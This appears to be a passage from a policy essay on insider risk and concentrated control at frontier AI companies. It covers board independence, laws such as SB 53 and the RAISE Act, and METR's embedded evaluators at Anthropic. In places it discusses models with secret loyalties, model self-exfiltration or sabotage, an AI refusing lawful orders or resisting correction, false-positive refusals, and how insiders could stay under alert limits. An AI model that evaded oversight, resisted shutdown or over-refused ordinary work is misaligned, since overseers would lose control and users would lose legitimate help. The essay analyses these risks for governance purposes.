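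The board's other committees need independence as well. Because the Trust controls most board seats, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. This gives her a formal role in choosing directors who may have to judge her brother, although it does not give the siblings control, because the Trust still elects most of the board.

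### Objections

Giving more people access to powerful AI also gives thieves, terrorists and foreign governments more ways to reach it. Sharing the model's answers is much safer than sharing its weights, because the company can still cut off a user. For most dangerous capabilities, only a few more parties need access. Expanding access from one person to 50 monitored people in several institutions would greatly reduce the risk of a coup, and would add much less risk of theft or misuse than expanding it from 50 to a million. The case for sharing access is weaker when a capability is so dangerous that one careless user could cause a disaster.

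Merging the leading AI projects into one involves a similar trade-off. A single project could spend more on security and would have no rival to race against. But the merger would remove the competitors whose models might expose a secret loyalty. Forethought advises against a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and recommends that any merged project answer to several branches of government.

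Another objection is that divided command is slow in an emergency. This is the main argument for letting a president order a nuclear launch alone, and it has some merit for military AI defending against an attack that lasts minutes. A government could authorise certain defensive actions in advance and require several people to approve anything beyond them. Most decisions at an AI company are far less urgent. A crisis is also when a leader can most easily demand exceptional powers, so the power to end an emergency should belong to someone other than the person who declared it.

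A model that can refuse its owner may also be harder to correct. If its training has given it a mistaken idea of legitimacy, it might refuse lawful orders from an elected government. In a constitutional crisis, each side may claim that the other is acting illegally, and people may reasonably not want an AI company's training to settle the dispute. Claude's constitution reduces this danger by allowing refusal but not resistance, so people can still shut the model down and fix it. But this also lets someone with bad intentions retrain it. Developers have to decide which people may correct the model and how many of them must agree, because better rules for the model cannot fully resolve this conflict.

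False alarms are a more ordinary problem, because planning a coup can look like lobbying, and people look for weaknesses in military computers to repair them as well as to attack them. If one request in a million were part of an illegitimate attempt to gain power, and a model wrongly refused one harmless request in 1,000, it would turn away about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it received. Users would complain, and a leader who wanted the safeguard gone would have a respectable reason to remove it. Reviewing patterns over many sessions should produce fewer mistakes than judging each request alone, but the reviewers must not all work for the person under suspicion.

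Sceptics can also point out that the scenarios need four things to happen: AI becomes capable enough, one group gets far ahead or institutions hand real power to AI, a leader wants to seize control, and the safeguards fail. If each had a 30% chance, given that the earlier ones had occurred, the total risk would be 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. At 60% each, it would be about 13%. Doubling each of these uncertain guesses makes the total risk 16 times as large, so it isn't surprising that informed people disagree.

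Forethought's researchers accept that all three of their risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than 2025's, and that two also depend on powerful institutions adopting it. They think the danger is significantly higher with a single leading project but still serious with several. Competition helps because rivals can inspect each other's models and supply AI to whoever opposes a coup. It helps less if companies keep their best models to themselves for months, since each chief executive could then have access to a model that nobody outside the company can examine.

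The uncertainty is a good argument against very burdensome measures, such as letting outsiders veto every use of AI by a government, but a weaker argument against light ones. An AI company can keep its Trust's seats filled, log the chief executive's use of its models and give a director access to those logs without slowing its research much. These steps would also catch a thief who stole the chief executive's password.

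## Outside checks: laws, disclosure and independent evaluators

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether one person at an AI company could copy the model weights or use a model without leaving a record. They would need to know who has access, which approvals the software enforces and who can waive them, but companies publish little of this. Since 2025, new laws and voluntary agreements have given regulators and a few independent evaluators some of this information.

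Internal deployment is the hardest case for outside checks, because customers, researchers and journalists can't examine a model that only staff use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Staff may also have "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do. If a manager used one to plan a cyberattack, outsiders might not know it existed.

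The gap between internal and public models could grow. A company that releases a model good at AI research also helps its competitors do research, so it has a reason to keep its best model to itself.

### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York all have rules relevant to insiders or internal use, but none specifically requires two people to approve access to a model.

| Rules | Two-person approval | Screening of staff | Disclosure | In effect |
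| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Background checks | To the EU's AI Office | Legal duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Partly public, partly to the state in confidence | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Much the same as California's | 1 January 2027 |

**The EU's code** is the only one with a screening requirement. It sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, which requires companies to reduce the most serious risks from general-purpose models. Signatories must "protect against insider threats, including in the form of (self-)exfiltration or sabotage", where self-exfiltration means a model copying itself out of the company. The code's measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights, though a company can substitute another measure that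 achieves the same aim. Signatories must also give the AI Office "a description of all security mitigations implemented" and explain how they have used the model, including to develop other models.

Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. A bigger weakness is that the Act isn't explicit about whether it covers a model used only inside a company, so a developer could argue that its most capable model is outside the rules until it goes on sale.

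California's *SB 53* relies on disclosure. It requires a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, which are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" and describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by its own people.

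The law sets no minimum standard for these protections. A company could probably comply while letting its chief executive copy the weights alone, as long as it described its approach honestly. But if it promises two-party control in its framework, it has to keep that promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

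Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. Legislators had considered making these assessments public but decided to keep the summaries confidential, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. SB 53 does not require an independent audit. The NSA told Congress that it had finished security measures that auditors later found incomplete. A company's summary could be wrong in the same way without anyone intending to mislead.

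A company may not have to tell the state about stolen model weights. SB 53 requires it to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and to state whether internal use was involved. The definition of such an incident, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of model weights", but only when death or injury results. If an engineer stole a model and sold it abroad, this clause might not require the company to report the theft until someone was hurt, by which time the state would have lost its best chance to limit the damage.

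Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough. This is true of single control points, since a company can disclose one and leave it in place. Disclosure is still useful, because regulators and investors cannot press a company to remove a control point they don't know about.

**New York's law** has nearly the same wording on internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The main difference is that the law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator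 might use that power to ask for specific figures, such as how many people can copy the weights, without a new law.

### Whistleblowers

When the person with too much control runs the company, an employee may be the only one who can warn outsiders. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to a manager, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company must not share the report with that person. This requirement fills a gap in Anthropic's own policy, which has no such rule for reports about its chief executive.

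The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it. Many of the people who could use Anthropic's models while its biological-weapons filters were off worked through outside firms. The EU's general whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, do protect contractors.

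Suppose a chief executive tells an ordinary engineer to turn off the logs for one account. SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover the engineer. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but giving a chief executive unlogged use of a model is not obviously illegal. The engineer would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had promised in its published framework to log everyone, because breaking that promise would violate SB 53.

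### A proposal for reporting on insiders

California and New York let companies decide what an internal-use report contains. In April 2026, Oscar Delaney and four colleagues proposed a common standard that would also satisfy the EU's code. A company would have to argue that neither the model nor a malicious employee is likely to cause a catastrophe, and support that argument with evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

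For insiders, "means" covers how much more harm they could do with the internal model than with models already on sale. The company would report controlled experiments on weapons and hacking, and test whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests even from authorised staff. Under "motive", it would describe its background checks, list security violations and state how many people it had flagged as possible risks.

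"Opportunity" is the most useful part for finding a single control point. The company would state roughly how many people can query a model, retrain it, use versions of it with fewer safeguards, or reach its weights, including the weights of retired but still capable models. It would also describe its logging, list the actions that need several people's approval, and report security tests that simulate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

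These numbers would give regulators information that no company makes public. A two-person rule gives far more protection in a group of 50 than in one of 2,000, and a regulator who saw the count would know which was closer to the actual size. The numbers on motive are harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety, but as the nuclear removal figures showed, it can also mean that nobody is looking. The proposal's list also has no specific item on who can waive an approval, so a company could answer every item without revealing that its chief executive can.

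A company would send an update every three months, or within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined its earlier argument. It would give regulators the section on insiders in a confidential annex, because details of vetting, monitoring and access rules could help a malicious employee get around them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of break-in tests.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that if only regulators read the annex, its value depends on whether they can judge it. An office that files the annexes unread would add no protection. If only one official reads them, that official is in a similar position to the security analyst who alone decides whether anyone else hears of an alert.

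### Bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That would restrain a chief executive who wanted a reckless release, but it wouldn't stop someone from misusing the model inside the company before then.

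The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators with the right powers could inspect the access systems directly, and a company could not remove them for asking difficult questions. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this might not cover harm that an insider causes on purpose. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028.

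### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that every frontier company do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the purpose as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

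Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can disclose that Anthropic required a redaction and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

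The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which shows that it was willing to challenge the company publicly on an important point.

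The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to rely largely on METR's judgement. Both reports also dealt with the pace of research, so they don't show who at Anthropic can act alone.

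### How independent is METR?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank examiners work for the government and banks cannot refuse them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

Gyges considers the most serious objection to be that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). It does accept free use of the companies' models. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient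 Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former head now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, but an accounting firm with similar ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot with several companies, and METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had shaped the terms. A company could leave without the public learning of it, and METR left out some unflattering claims. If evaluators had the right to announce that a company had withdrawn access, companies would have more reason not to withdraw it.

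Gyges's point about staff numbers applies less to checking who holds control. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so six people cannot follow everything Anthropic does. But two or three people with the right access could count the people who can copy the weights, list the exceptions, and plant a few bad requests to see whether approvers refuse them. METR would need Anthropic's agreement to do this, and Anthropic should give it.

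Legal powers would make evaluators harder to remove but would not ensure that they act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

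### Outsiders as new insiders

Every evaluator with employee-like access is another person who could leak, steal or be coerced. At the earlier illustrative rate of one bad person in a thousand, a team of six has about a 0.6% chance of including at least one. Anthropic already shows its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and a group of 200 has an 18.1% chance. Adding six evaluators raises that to 18.6%, a small increase in risk in return for an assessment that doesn't depend on the company's managers. The added risk would be larger if several organisations each sent large teams, or if evaluators could copy the weights.

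Evaluators are also targets for outside attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed, but they failed. METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

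METR's security measures resemble those of the companies it examines. A description METR published in February 2026 lists background checks, physical login keys and six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its answers, and staff refer to the model by an animal codename even in private. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. These measures limit what one disloyal evaluator could take, though METR wrote the description itself and has published no test of how well they work.

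The simplest protection is to give evaluators less power than employees. They can read access lists and logs on company computers without being able to change anything, and most of their work does not need the weights. But repeating another team's test of a model may require them, as Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has pointed out. The company being evaluated could run such tests on its own machines, under the same two-party control that applies to its engineers.

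### Government as the single control point

A government strong enough to check a chief executive could become a more dangerous control point than the executive. All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. A president could press the secretary to block a rival's model, or to approve a dangerous one in exchange for a version without safeguards. Forethought's researchers named heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, so a law that checks chief executives should not give one politician control of every frontier model.

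The risk of government oversight depends largely on which powers the government gets. An official who can inspect a company and block a release can do harm by favouritism or delay, but one who can also copy the weights or give the model orders could do much worse. Congress could grant the powers to inspect and block while withholding the powers to copy the weights and direct the model.

A law could also spread the regulator's authority among several people. Five commissioners from both parties would be harder to capture than one secretary, but only if the president could not dismiss them at will. In 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law could also let courts review decisions to block a model and require the regulator to report to both parties in Congress. These checks would not depend on the commissioners keeping their jobs.

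Overlapping laws also help. If a company has to report to California, New York and the EU, no single official can suppress a warning. Companies dislike the duplication, but a common report format, such as the one Delaney and colleagues propose, would reduce the extra work without reducing the number of readers.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

When AI companies tell regulators about their security, they create another set of records that hackers could steal. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A file of every AI company's weak points would be just as tempting to a foreign state. Regulators could reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive details at each company's offices and keeping only their conclusions.

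Withholding the details from the public also has a drawback. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop good safety standards while outsiders have to rely on experts' unexplained judgements. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict on that question is hard to trust without the evidence. It is much easier to establish who can copy a file, so an evaluator could confirm a published count of those people with little risk of a disagreement over method.

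Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "open design" holds that a protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works, which helps a company decide what it can publish and what it should keep secret. ICANN follows this principle when it broadcasts its key ceremonies and publishes the PIN for the officers' cards. An AI company could similarly publish how many people can access the weights, how many must approve a request, how many exceptions exist and whether the rules bind the chief executive. A thief would learn little from this if the controls are sound.

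An insider who knows which transfers set off an alert can stay just below the limit, so the company should keep its alert limits, the timing of its tests and the names of its approvers secret, and let evaluators check them in private. But if a company refuses to publish even the number of people with access, it most likely either doesn't know the number or is embarrassed by it.
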